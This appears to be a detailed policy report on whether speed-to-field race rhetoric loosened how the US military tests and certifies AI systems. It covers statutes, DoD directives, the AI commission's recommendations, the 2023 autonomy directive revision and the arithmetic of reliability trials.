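# Did speed-to-field rhetoric change how militaries test and certify AI systems?

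## How military systems are tested, and what would count as loosening

Before a military puts a new weapon or piece of software into service, it has to find out whether it works. The United States does this through a sequence of tests and approvals. Congress requires some of them by law, and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War in official documents since late 2025) requires the rest through its own policies. Engineers call this process TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It checks whether a system meets its specification and does what its users need. Good TEVV produces assurance. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, takes its definition of assurance from an international engineering standard: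 assurance means "grounds for justified confidence", and the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need.

Since about 2018, US and allied officials have argued that a rival, usually China, will gain a decisive lead unless their own militaries field AI faster. This argument, called race framing here, puts pressure on every step that takes time, including testing. It is hard to establish whether the argument changed testing, because a military can loosen its testing under existing rules or rewrite the rules without loosening it.

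### From prototype to fielding

A US system ordinarily passes through six steps, which overlap in practice.

| Step | Who decides | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The programme office; a Pentagon under secretary approves the strategy for the largest programmes | Mostly policy |
| Operational testing | Service test agencies run it; the independent test office approves plans for major and designated programmes | Statute (10 U.S.C. 139 and 4171), with detail in policy |
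| Live-fire testing | Service test organisations run it; only the Secretary of Defense can waive it | Statute (10 U.S.C. 4172), which policy extends |
| Security authorization | An authorizing official | A general statutory duty; the procedure is policy |
| Legal review | Military lawyers, plus top officials for certain autonomous weapons | Policy |
| Fielding decision | The milestone decision authority | Statute for full production of major programmes; otherwise mostly policy |

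During design, the developer and the programme office (the team that manages the purchase) run developmental tests to find and fix faults. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes on the oversight list and advises on the others. For autonomous systems, the department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) recommends methods such as assurance cases (structured arguments that tie each claim about a system to evidence) and adversarial testing. Programme managers are not legally required to follow the guidebook.

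Operational testing is the step with the strongest legal basis. According to the National Academies, in 1971 Congress began requiring reports on operational test results, and the Pentagon told the services to assign these tests to field commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress added an office above the services, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), here called the independent test office. The current text of Section 139 of Title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to learn whether typical military users can fight effectively with the equipment. The Director is a civilian who may take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense, works independently of the officials who buy weapons, and may only advise on developmental testing. A President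 who removes a Director must tell both houses of Congress why.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars operational testing of a major programme until the Director approves the test plan and its funding in writing. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also fill in combat. An assessment that rests on simulation or paperwork alone does not count as the initial operational test. The programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until that test is complete and Congress has the Director's report.

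The gate has two limits. First, it applies only to full production. The Pentagon may use a system in operations before then, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable afterwards, so a weapon can lawfully be in combat before anyone has finished testing it. Second, the Director has no veto over the weapon itself. The statute works by making unfavourable findings hard to hide, and production can go ahead despite them as long as Congress has received the report.

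The production gate does little to constrain software, since copies cost almost nothing and there is no small first batch. The requirement to test software comes instead from policy. The Department of Defense instruction requires an initial operational test before fielding on the software pathway. Policy also governs much of the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding that allows delivery within two to five years. Congress created this route in the fiscal 2016 defence act and, as Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA* reported, later wrote it into Title 10. For the middle tier, the instruction calls for an "operational demonstration". Testers must run it as though it were a full initial operational test if the product will go straight into service, but a preliminary evaluation is enough if the product will move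 to another purchasing route.

Live-fire testing involves firing at a system or firing the system at a target. Under section 4172 of the U.S. Code, major systems with features that protect their users must undergo realistic survivability tests before full production, and missiles and major munitions must undergo lethality tests. Upgrades likely to significantly affect survivability or lethality must also be tested. The Secretary of Defense may waive the tests as unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain what evaluation will replace them. In wartime the President may suspend the section. An uncrewed drone would probably not need survivability tests unless the Secretary designated it as covered. Pentagon policy also covers cyber and electronic attack. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds data poisoning (corrupting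 the data a model learns from) and evasion (inputs designed to fool the model).

Software also needs an authorization to operate before it may run on a US government network. A senior authorizing official grants it and thereby accepts the cyber risk. The general duty to secure federal systems is statutory, but the procedure is set by policy and is still growing. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported a new manual on cyber developmental testing in March 2026.

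Military lawyers review new weapons for compliance with the law of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to do this. The United States never joined the protocol and conducts the reviews under its own policy. Senior officials must also review and approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

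The milestone decision authority, usually a senior acquisition official in the service concerned, makes the final decision by weighing the test results against cost, schedule and need. Much of what this official must weigh for an AI system is required by documents that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

### Why AI strains the sequence

The sequence suits machines whose design stays fixed once engineers settle it. In ordinary software, programmers write the decision logic and a tester can read it. An AI model derives its logic from patterns in training data, and the Department of Defense manual on AI warns that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. A tester learns little from reading the code, and so has to sample the model's behaviour and draw conclusions from the sample.

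Test samples mislead when conditions in the field differ from the training data. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described current systems as often brittle at the limits of their competence, and said those limits are hard to locate in advance. A model that learned to spot vehicles in dry summer terrain may do badly in snow, and its developers may not find out until it is used there. The manual's remedy is an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data.

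A developer may retrain a model monthly, and even an unchanged model can perform worse as the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage, a problem known as drift. A single test before production shows only how one version performed at one time, so the manual requires programme managers to decide in advance which events after fielding will trigger new tests.

People trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, so a model's accuracy alone does not predict how well a crew will do with it. Testers also have to measure whether users can anticipate the system's actions and step in when it goes wrong. Removing the operator avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because nobody is left to catch the system's errors. The Department of War's developmental testing office cites the removal of human operators as a reason to evaluate autonomous systems iteratively, as their capabilities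 grow.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a drone must pick out an armoured vehicle and ignore the lorry beside it. One trial is one pass over a test range, and the drone either succeeds or fails. If it succeeds with probability R each time, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials in a row with probability R^n. To show with confidence C that reliability is at least R, testers need enough trials that a drone at or below that level would be unlikely to get through all of them. That means R^n must be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials with no failures allowed:

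n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence requires 299 trials without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, rounded up). At the same confidence, 90% reliability requires 29 trials and 99.9% requires 2,995. Each extra nine requires roughly ten times as many trials.

The plan is also hard on the developer. A drone with a true reliability of 99% would pass all 299 trials only about one time in twenty, and a drone at 99.9% would fail the plan about a quarter of the time. Testers can give a reliable drone a better chance of passing by allowing one failure, but then they need 473 trials.

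If the developer retrained the model every month and each update counted as a new system, the requirement would be 12 × 299, or 3,588, trials a year. At ten trials a day, they would occupy the range for 359 days. They would also support a claim about only one mix of conditions. A separate 99% claim for snow, or for night, would need its own 299 trials.

Few programmes could sustain that much testing. They would have to claim lower reliability (at 90%, twelve updates need 348 trials), update less often, or let testers count evidence from earlier versions. Simulation can replace some live trials where testers have validated it against live results, but a major programme cannot lawfully rely on it alone.

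### When old evidence still counts

There is a strong case for reusing earlier test evidence when a change does not affect the tested part. New radio firmware should not alter how the drone recognises a vehicle, and a modest set of regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken, can confirm that it hasn't. The case is weaker after retraining, which can change the system's behaviour anywhere, including in situations where the previous version did well. A new setting can also change how the system behaves, and the commission wanted each system's documentation to include requirements for retesting when users take it into a different scenario.

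Under the Department of Defense instruction, testers can reuse data from earlier tests after scoring it against set criteria. They review data they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. The instruction also recommends Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate from earlier tests and revise it as new results arrive.

If testers judge that results from the last version deserve 80% of their original weight, the earlier 299 successes count as about 239, and 60 new trials bring the total back to 299. Twelve updates then take 720 trials instead of 3,588, or 1,800 if the weight is 50%. The saving depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. Hurried testers could choose a generous one without changing any rule, and the paperwork would look the same as before.

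Repeat operational testing of an updated AI model depends almost wholly on policy, and on whether anyone applies it, because the statutes do little to require it. Section 4172 covers significant upgrades, but only for survivability and lethality. Section 4171 requires operational testing before a programme moves into full production, but makes no provision for later versions of the software. The instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems, but sets no number or interval.

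### Four measures of loosening

Loosening here means accepting weaker or less independent evidence before people rely on a system. A shorter test is not looser if it yields the same confidence. Four aspects of the process can change, and one can change without the others.

Changes to written rules are the easiest to observe. A rule loosens if it drops a required step, makes a duty optional, or moves an approval from an independent tester to the office that wants the system fielded. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Director a new duty to align operational testing with the objectives of the acquisition system. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), those objectives now centre on providing capabilities "expeditiously". The same act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. According to *An Industry Guide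 to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025), section 218 offers alternative test pathways to certain software and fast-moving programmes, while section 224 adds oversight of some test programmes. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, in the text on Bill Sponsor, would already amend section 218 by tying one of its provisions to the software pathway. Whether all this amounts to loosening depends on what evidence the alternative pathways require. Waivers belong under this heading too, because a power to set rules aside, such as that of the board in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, can loosen requirements without changing their text.

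A testing office needs enough staff and money to carry out the rules. Section 139 entitles the Director to "sufficient professional staff" without specifying a number, and it was in force when the Pentagon cut the office in May 2025. Budgets and headcounts are fairly good evidence of an office's capacity but poorer evidence of the quality of its work, since a smaller office might concentrate on the programmes that matter most.

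Coverage is the share of programmes that face independent scrutiny. The independent test office reviews plans and results for the programmes on its oversight list, and the Director can designate a programme that falls below the statutory size threshold. That power matters more as the threshold rises. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, notes that section 1804 of the fiscal 2026 act raised the dollar thresholds for major programmes, so fewer will face the stricter requirements. Coverage can also fall without any decision about testing, if the Pentagon buys more of its AI through small contracts and fast routes. Measuring coverage therefore requires counting the programmes off the list as well as those on it.

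How militaries test real systems in practice matters most, but it is also the hardest thing to observe. Evidence of loosening would be skipped or shortened tests, waivers, and systems in use before their operational test reports. The law gives outsiders one source for this, the Director's annual report, which must assess waivers of and deviations from test requirements and have an unclassified version for Congress. But a programme off the oversight list may leave no public record, so a lack of reported failures there is weak evidence that testing went well.

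### Telling whether the race argument was the cause

Before attributing a change to the race argument, we first have to check its timing. A change that began before the argument took hold cannot be its effect, and one that followed a speech by a few weeks was probably already in preparation. The middle tier, for example, dates from the fiscal 2016 act, two years before the period in question. The race argument of 2018 did not create it, though later officials may have used it more because of the race.

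The reason a document gives for a change counts for more, if read with some suspicion. References to rivals and lost advantage are now so common in US defence documents that their presence proves little. A passage that links a specific change in testing to a rival's pace is better evidence. Race framing can also be used to argue for better testing. Writing about AI and autonomy across the joint force, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited development at "breakneck pace" in the United States and among its adversaries as grounds for building a proper test framework now (CNAS 2025).

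Rival explanations for changes in testing also need fair consideration, and each predicts different evidence. If the cause is cost cutting, cuts should affect many offices at once and come with a figure for savings. If it is modern software methods, testers should be involved earlier and tests should become smaller and more frequent, with no fall in the total evidence. If it is lessons from Ukraine, there should be quick feedback from troops and frequent changes to cheap drones.

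A test procedure may become faster because its methods have improved, so speed alone does not prove race pressure. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, compared Pentagon test policy with the practice of leading companies. It found that the rules for major and middle-tier programmes largely lacked early tester involvement, iterative testing and continuous user feedback. The Pentagon and the services agreed fully with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. Revisions that follow the audit's recommendations might both speed up fielding and improve the test evidence.

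Comparison with other countries provides a check that American documents cannot. Britain, Australia and the European members of NATO have faced similar arguments about China and Russia. If their officials used the same language but kept their test requirements, the language alone would not explain a change in the United States, though differences in law and programme size would complicate the comparison. Ukraine is harder to use because its forces are at war and have needed working weapons within weeks, so loose testing there would be better evidence of the effects of combat than of the effects of talk of a race.

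## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

When Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, the Pentagon's rules for testing autonomous weapons were almost six years old. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, before officials began describing military AI as a race. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Any later loosening of the rules for such weapons has to be judged against the directive's text.

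### The rules the commission inherited

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, along with realistic developmental and operational testing. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that appears when a system operates in a complicated environment. The weapon must also work against an enemy who adapts to it. For weapons that need senior review, the evidence must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack or a loss of control. More dangerous weapons therefore need stronger evidence, but officials decide how much stronger because the directive sets no pass mark.

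The directive requires more than the statutes do when a system is updated. Any change after the initial operational test requires new verification and testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers run regression tests and look for new operating states, which are the program's modes, such as searching or tracking. They also check the state transition matrix, a table of the program's possible moves between modes. Each new or revised mode needs its own testing, and if the matrix changes, the independent test office may order a new operational test of the whole system.

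This scheme suits software with explicit modes. Retraining a drone's vehicle recogniser may change what the drone treats as a target without changing any mode or transition. The general duty to retest would still apply, but the change might not trigger a full operational test.

Senior review covered a narrower group of weapons, which two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a human operator has selected, did not need this approval, and neither did supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack, as long as they did not select people as targets. The directive did not cover unarmed drones.

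In cases of urgent military need, the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirements of senior review, except the legal review. The waiver clause applies to the directive's section on senior review, not to its separate section on testing. On a plain reading, systems still had to be tested in an emergency, but the check by top officials that the testing had been good enough could be waived. The clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to inform Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017, was in force while the commission sat and kept the demand for rigorous verification and realistic testing.

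The Pentagon had also set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI across the services. According to NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the department requested $290 million for the centre for fiscal 2021, up from $242 million the year before. The JAIC was building a shared software environment for AI developers, and the commission hoped this environment would eventually include a good set of test tools.

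In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliability, the principle most relevant to testing, calls for AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The commission welcomed the principles as an important step. They created no test and gave nobody the power to stop a programme, though the Pentagon tied them to weapons approval when it revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023.

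### The case for speed

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. The other 13 members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to the government. The commission's final report appeared in March 2021. In its *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

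NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the summary of the final report's third chapter, describes an AI-ready Pentagon as one whose troops have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition does not require evidence that the AI works, so a force could meet it with poorly tested software. The chapter also tells senior leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". This may mean only that they should fund projects that could fail, which is sensible advice for research. But the sentence does not separate risk in research from risk in the field, so an official could use it to defend either.

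NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* recommends that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, compared with an estimated $1.5 billion at the time. The commission warned that its spending estimates had large margins of error.

The commission treated a rival's carelessness as a danger in itself, and it did not propose in any of these documents to test less because rivals do. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) called Russia irresponsible for trying out autonomous systems on the battlefield in Syria. It also expressed concern that authoritarian states would field AI without the rigorous testing that guides the US military.

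### What it asked for on testing

NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, from July 2020, contains the most detailed proposals. The commission found that the Pentagon traditionally left testing to the last stages of development, which does not suit software that changes constantly. Service laboratories struggled to maintain test equipment because their funding came project by project. Much of the test workforce also lacked the technical expertise.

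The table lists the main testing recommendations. The March 2021 entries follow the commission's summary of chapter 7, on "justified confidence".

| Recommendation | Date | Responsible body | Deadline or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for testing AI | July 2020 | A lead office chosen by the Secretary of Defense | Six months from tasking; no sum |
| Shared tools for building virtual and part-virtual test beds | July 2020 | A lead office chosen by the Secretary of Defense | A roadmap, undated; no sum |
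| Outside test beds for commercial AI | July 2020 | The Pentagon pays; research centres or contractors run them | No sum |
| More freedom for defence laboratories to build infrastructure, including test beds | July 2020 | Congress | Raise the $6 million cap; no new figure |
| More research on how to test AI, and on its security and robustness | March 2021 | Federal government | No sum |
| New test policies, continuous testing, shared tools and updated ranges | March 2021 | The Pentagon | No sum |
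| Standards, performance metrics and tools, regularly refreshed | March 2021 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No sum |
| Auditing, and a review mechanism for the highest-risk systems | March 2021 | National security agencies and their overseers | No sum |

The framework was the centrepiece, and it would have required programmes to write testable specifications and to choose training and test data by common quality standards. It would also have defined when a new setting or the passage of time required a new evaluation. Testing would start with the AI component, then extend to the whole system, its human users and finally its operations. Programmes with similar tasks, such as finding objects in overhead images, would share a core set of tests so that officials could compare rival products.

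The commission cited the carmaker Tesla as an example of how to handle updates. Tesla's cars send data back to the company, which retrains its models in a controlled environment and releases an update only after testing the changes. The commission expected the Pentagon to work similarly and not to let safety-critical systems learn on their own in the field. This would deal with the retrained recogniser better than the 2012 directive does, because the Pentagon would test every new model, whether or not the software's modes had changed.

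The commission did want fewer security approvals. An authorization to operate often took months, and AI researchers and developers blamed it for delays. Under the commission's proposal, an official would accept another office's authorization by default or explain why it was inadequate. Officials could also approve a software platform and its testing process once, instead of approving each release. Automated checks would then run on every version, and the platform would lose its approval if performance fell outside set limits. If the checks were good, this might produce more evidence than the old paperwork did. But they would mainly test security, and a model that passes a security scan can still fail at its task, such as recognising a lorry in snow.

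The commission's spending recommendations favored AI research over testing. The only dollar figure in any of these testing proposals is the existing $6 million cap on a laboratory's infrastructure projects. Some of the $8 billion a year for AI research could have paid for work on testing, but the commission did not reserve a share for it in its summaries, so the Pentagon could have followed the spending advice and multiplied its AI projects without adding any testers.

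### Would testing speed adoption?

The commission did not accept that speed and testing were at odds. Chapter 7 argues that if AI systems routinely fail, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The 2020 memo adds an engineering argument that earlier and more realistic tests make deployment quicker and cheaper, and that a common framework shortens the test cycle. The engineering argument is easier to defend than the one about adoption and funding.

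Suppose one system in five has a serious fault. Fixing it takes 10 weeks during development but 40 weeks after fielding, because the developer has to withdraw the system and win back its users. A test that catches every such fault saves 30 weeks on one system in five, or an average of six weeks per system. A test that takes less than six weeks therefore speeds up the whole effort. If half of all systems have such faults, even a 15-week test adds no time overall. The commission's argument is therefore strongest for immature technology, and most military AI was immature in 2020. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, makes the same point when it recommends early testing of how people and machines work together to avoid "costly rework".

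The time that testing saves is visible only if repairs made after the system enters service are counted. A programme office with a 2025 deadline does the testing before the deadline and the repairs after it. Skipping the test therefore looks faster when measured by the date of first fielding, even if it takes more time overall. The "AI-ready" goal was a deadline of this kind, so it worked against the commission's own argument.

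The claim about trust has some expert support. In a 2023 study of AI testing in the Air Force, the National Academies concluded that AI lacked the kind of test policies that had guided flight testing for 70 years, and that this made it harder to win acceptance from the service and the public. This is an informed judgement, but the committee did not compare how quickly units adopted tested and untested systems.

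A lack of testing may not always hold back adoption. The commission itself warned that people sometimes trust machines too much, and operators who do so will not wait for test results. In 2023, slides from DOT&E, the independent test office, listed the risk that the services would field AI before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. That risk would be small if a lack of testing reliably stopped adoption. Testing also does its job when it shows that a system is not worth having, in which case confidence should fall and adoption should stop.

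The argument that testing saves time may have helped persuade officials who cared mainly about speed to support it, but it makes testing's value depend on the time saved. Some tests are worth doing even if they slow fielding, because the weapon could kill the wrong people, and the case for those tests has to rest on safety.

### Whether the race message drowned out the testing message

Critics of race rhetoric had worried about this before the commission's final report. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that talk of a race might help start one. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe AI. Both works describe the risk the commission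 ran by making China's progress its main argument.

The commissioners distinguished speed from haste. Their January 2021 draft borrowed a motto from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry". They wrote that all AI systems need rigorous testing and safeguards, and that hurrying would be dangerous if it undermined public confidence. But they also argued that delay could harm a later generation by leaving it to face a modern enemy with old equipment.

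That position is reasonable, but it gives a programme manager little guidance. Chapter 7 leaves those in charge to decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence". Without a minimum standard, officials can disagree about whether a programme is moving quickly or being hurried. The commission could have tied the 2025 goal to a test requirement, for example by counting a unit as AI-ready only if its systems had passed an operational test.

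The early publicity suggests that the critics had a point. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* described fielding AI quickly as the main message of the report, which runs to more than 700 pages. Work had summarized the report in four pillars: leadership, talent, hardware and investment. The chair and vice chair's letter emphasizes the same four areas, so journalists were not solely responsible for the omission of testing. Specialists did notice chapter 7, however. The National Academies' 2023 study quoted and endorsed its main testing recommendation.

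### What became of the recommendations

In March 2021, Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* noted that the latest defence policy bill had already included several of the commission's ideas. That legislation also directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the institute published in January 2023. The framework partly met the recommendations for NIST in chapter 7, but Congress had ordered it before the final report came out, and a voluntary framework for all kinds of AI falls far short of a military test standard.

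The Pentagon moved more slowly. The commission had wanted a common testing framework within six months of an order to write one. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force still had no service-wide policies or infrastructure for testing AI-enabled autonomous systems, and no service-wide group of AI experts. The Pentagon published its guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025, more than four years after the July 2020 memo. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems recommends continuous testing, which the commission had pressed for since 2020.

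The shared tools and test ranges lagged too. In 2021, the National Academies said the Pentagon's test ranges were "under great stress" and had problems with capacity and digital infrastructure. In March 2025, CNAS, which also called for a test framework, was still asking for common, validated simulation tools, much as the commission had in 2020.

The race argument alone does not explain these delays. The commission had said from the start that many of the necessary test methods did not yet exist and would need research, and skilled testers were in short supply. The race argument did not weaken the 2012 directive's testing rules in these years, and the commission used it to ask for more testing. But the commission attached a date and billions of dollars to adopting AI, while most of its requests for testing had no date or dollar amount.

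## The test rules written for AI, 2021 to early 2025

In May 2021, two months after the commission's final report, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the Pentagon to put its five ethical principles for AI into practice. Her memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021) covers AI of any scale, from weapons to business software. It calls for a test and validation framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. A confidence measure estimates how likely each of a model's answers is to be correct. It is useful only if it is accurate, so testers would have to check that a drone reporting 90% confidence is right about nine times in ten.

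The memo gave offices 14 days to name members of a working council, which included the independent test office, and gave the council 150 days to finish a plan. It set no date for the test framework. In the memo, Hicks justified the work by citing American values and the need for trust among troops and the public, and she named no rival country.

The plan was due in October 2021 and came out in 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It has 64 tasks under the memo's six headings: governance, troops' trust in AI, the AI product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation with industry and allies, and the workforce. The test framework is under trust, but the requirements tasks also matter to testers, who cannot check a requirement that is too vague to measure. The Pathway assigned work to Pentagon offices but did not set a test that any particular system had to pass. In 2023,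 the Pentagon required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pathway.

### Directive 3000.09 before and after 2023

The Pentagon issued its revised directive on autonomy in weapons on 25 January 2023 and was ordered in 2026 to rewrite it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, and that experts thought it clarified the review procedure without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. The testing rules changed more than this suggests.

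| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the testing rules | Purchasing routes not mentioned | Every purchasing route, on or off the oversight list | Grew |
| Verification | Rigorous, for hardware and software | The same, plus repeated cyber testing and checks that AI is robust | Grew |
| Realistic testing | Must "ensure" that weapons work against an adapting enemy | Must give "sufficient confidence" that they do | Stayed, in softer words |
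| Retesting after changes | Regression test after any change; tests of every new mode | "Appropriate" tests, with the independent test office directing those of new modes | Fixed steps shrank |
| Monitoring in service | None specified | Services must watch for changes that call for new tests | Grew |
| Senior review | Two stages, 11 conditions | Two stages, 14 conditions, but more weapons exempt | Mixed |
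| Urgent-need waiver | Three officials ask together; legal review excluded | Any one of four may ask; the exclusion is gone | Safeguards shrank |

The new Department of Defense text also defines fielding for the first time. The definition includes middle-tier purchases and prototypes that go into operational use, so a programme manager cannot avoid the testing requirement by choosing a faster route. But for weapons outside the independent test office's oversight, each military service largely judges whether its own tests were rigorous.

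Testers must verify that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the test is only as demanding as those requirements. A drone designed for clear weather could pass without flying in fog. Testers must also confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. Before fielding, officials must see evidence that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Update speed is therefore a safety requirement, but fast updates improve safety only if someone tests them too.

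*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a set of notes on the new text, points out the softer wording on realistic testing. "Sufficient confidence" is closer to what testing can deliver, since no practical number of trials can "ensure" success. However, the directive's section on testing still uses "ensure".

The 2023 directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be.

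The revision gave officials the most new discretion over retesting. It no longer requires the regression test, and Scharre welcomed the freedom to choose other methods because the technology changes so quickly. There is a good technical case for this, since a regression test written for fixed code may miss what retraining does to a neural network. However, several of the retesting duties now apply "as directed by" the independent test office. If that office lacked the staff to give directions, some retests might never happen, even with the rule unchanged.

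The revision covers the retrained vehicle recogniser better than the 2012 text did. Testers must now look for "other relevant changes" as well as new modes, and the service that owns a weapon must monitor it for changes in design or environment that call for more testing. A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or environment differ substantially from what officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, small monthly changes can add up to a substantial one. The directive does not define how large a difference must be to count as substantial.

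Senior review still has two stages. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs now takes part instead of the Chairman, along with a different pair of under secretaries at each stage. The officials must check before development that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place.

More weapons can now skip this review. The old text exempted supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend them over a network, with no people nearby, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the Navy's ship combat system, mounted on an uncrewed vessel. The old text would have required senior approval for this system, but the new one does not if a remote operator supervises it and it attacks only objects. The testing rules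 still apply to these weapons, but top officials no longer have to check the results.

The revision also tried to stop programmes from missing the review by accident. Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A new working group advises programmes that are unsure whether they need the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), its members include the independent test office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the successor to the JAIC.

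The urgent-need waiver became easier to request. As Scharre pointed out, the drafters replaced "and" with "or" in the list of officials who may ask the Deputy Secretary for one, so only one of them has to ask. The clause also no longer excludes the legal review from the waiver, but another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so the effect is uncertain. As in 2012, the waiver does not cover the section on testing, which now repeats the duties to monitor the weapon and to test whether it can be reprogrammed.

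Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon had needed approval, or perhaps the Pentagon kept its reviews secret.

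The race argument is a weak explanation for the revision as a whole. The directive names no rival country, and Scharre connects the changes to the Pentagon's 2018 reorganization, the rise of deep learning and confusion about the old procedure. The wider exemptions and easier waiver would help an official in a hurry, but the directive gives no reason for either.

### The 2023 adoption strategy

Speed was much more prominent in November 2023. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage". In the department's announcement, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), Hicks spoke of integrating AI "responsibly and at speed". The strategy presents faster adoption partly as a way to counter competitors' "coercive measures", a fairly mild form of race framing.

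It also calls sound processes for testing and validation "imperative for Responsible AI", in a passage quoted in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). This is a statement of principle, and testers had to look elsewhere for procedures. The Pentagon's most detailed rules for testing AI came a year later, which suggests that the push for speed did not quickly weaken the written rules.

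### The December 2024 manual

The independent test office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as the general instruction it implements, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual is binding and covers every purchasing route, as well as programmes under special secrecy controls.

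Many of the procedures in the Department of Defense manual concern data. The manual provides for four datasets. Developers train a model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers to measure what the finished model can do. The fourth is an independent test set that developers never see. The manual also tells testers to work with programme managers on contracts that give testers access to the training data and the model's internal parameters. Without the training data, testers could not tell whether the drone had learned to recognise armoured vehicles in general or was succeeding because the test images closely resembled those it had trained on.

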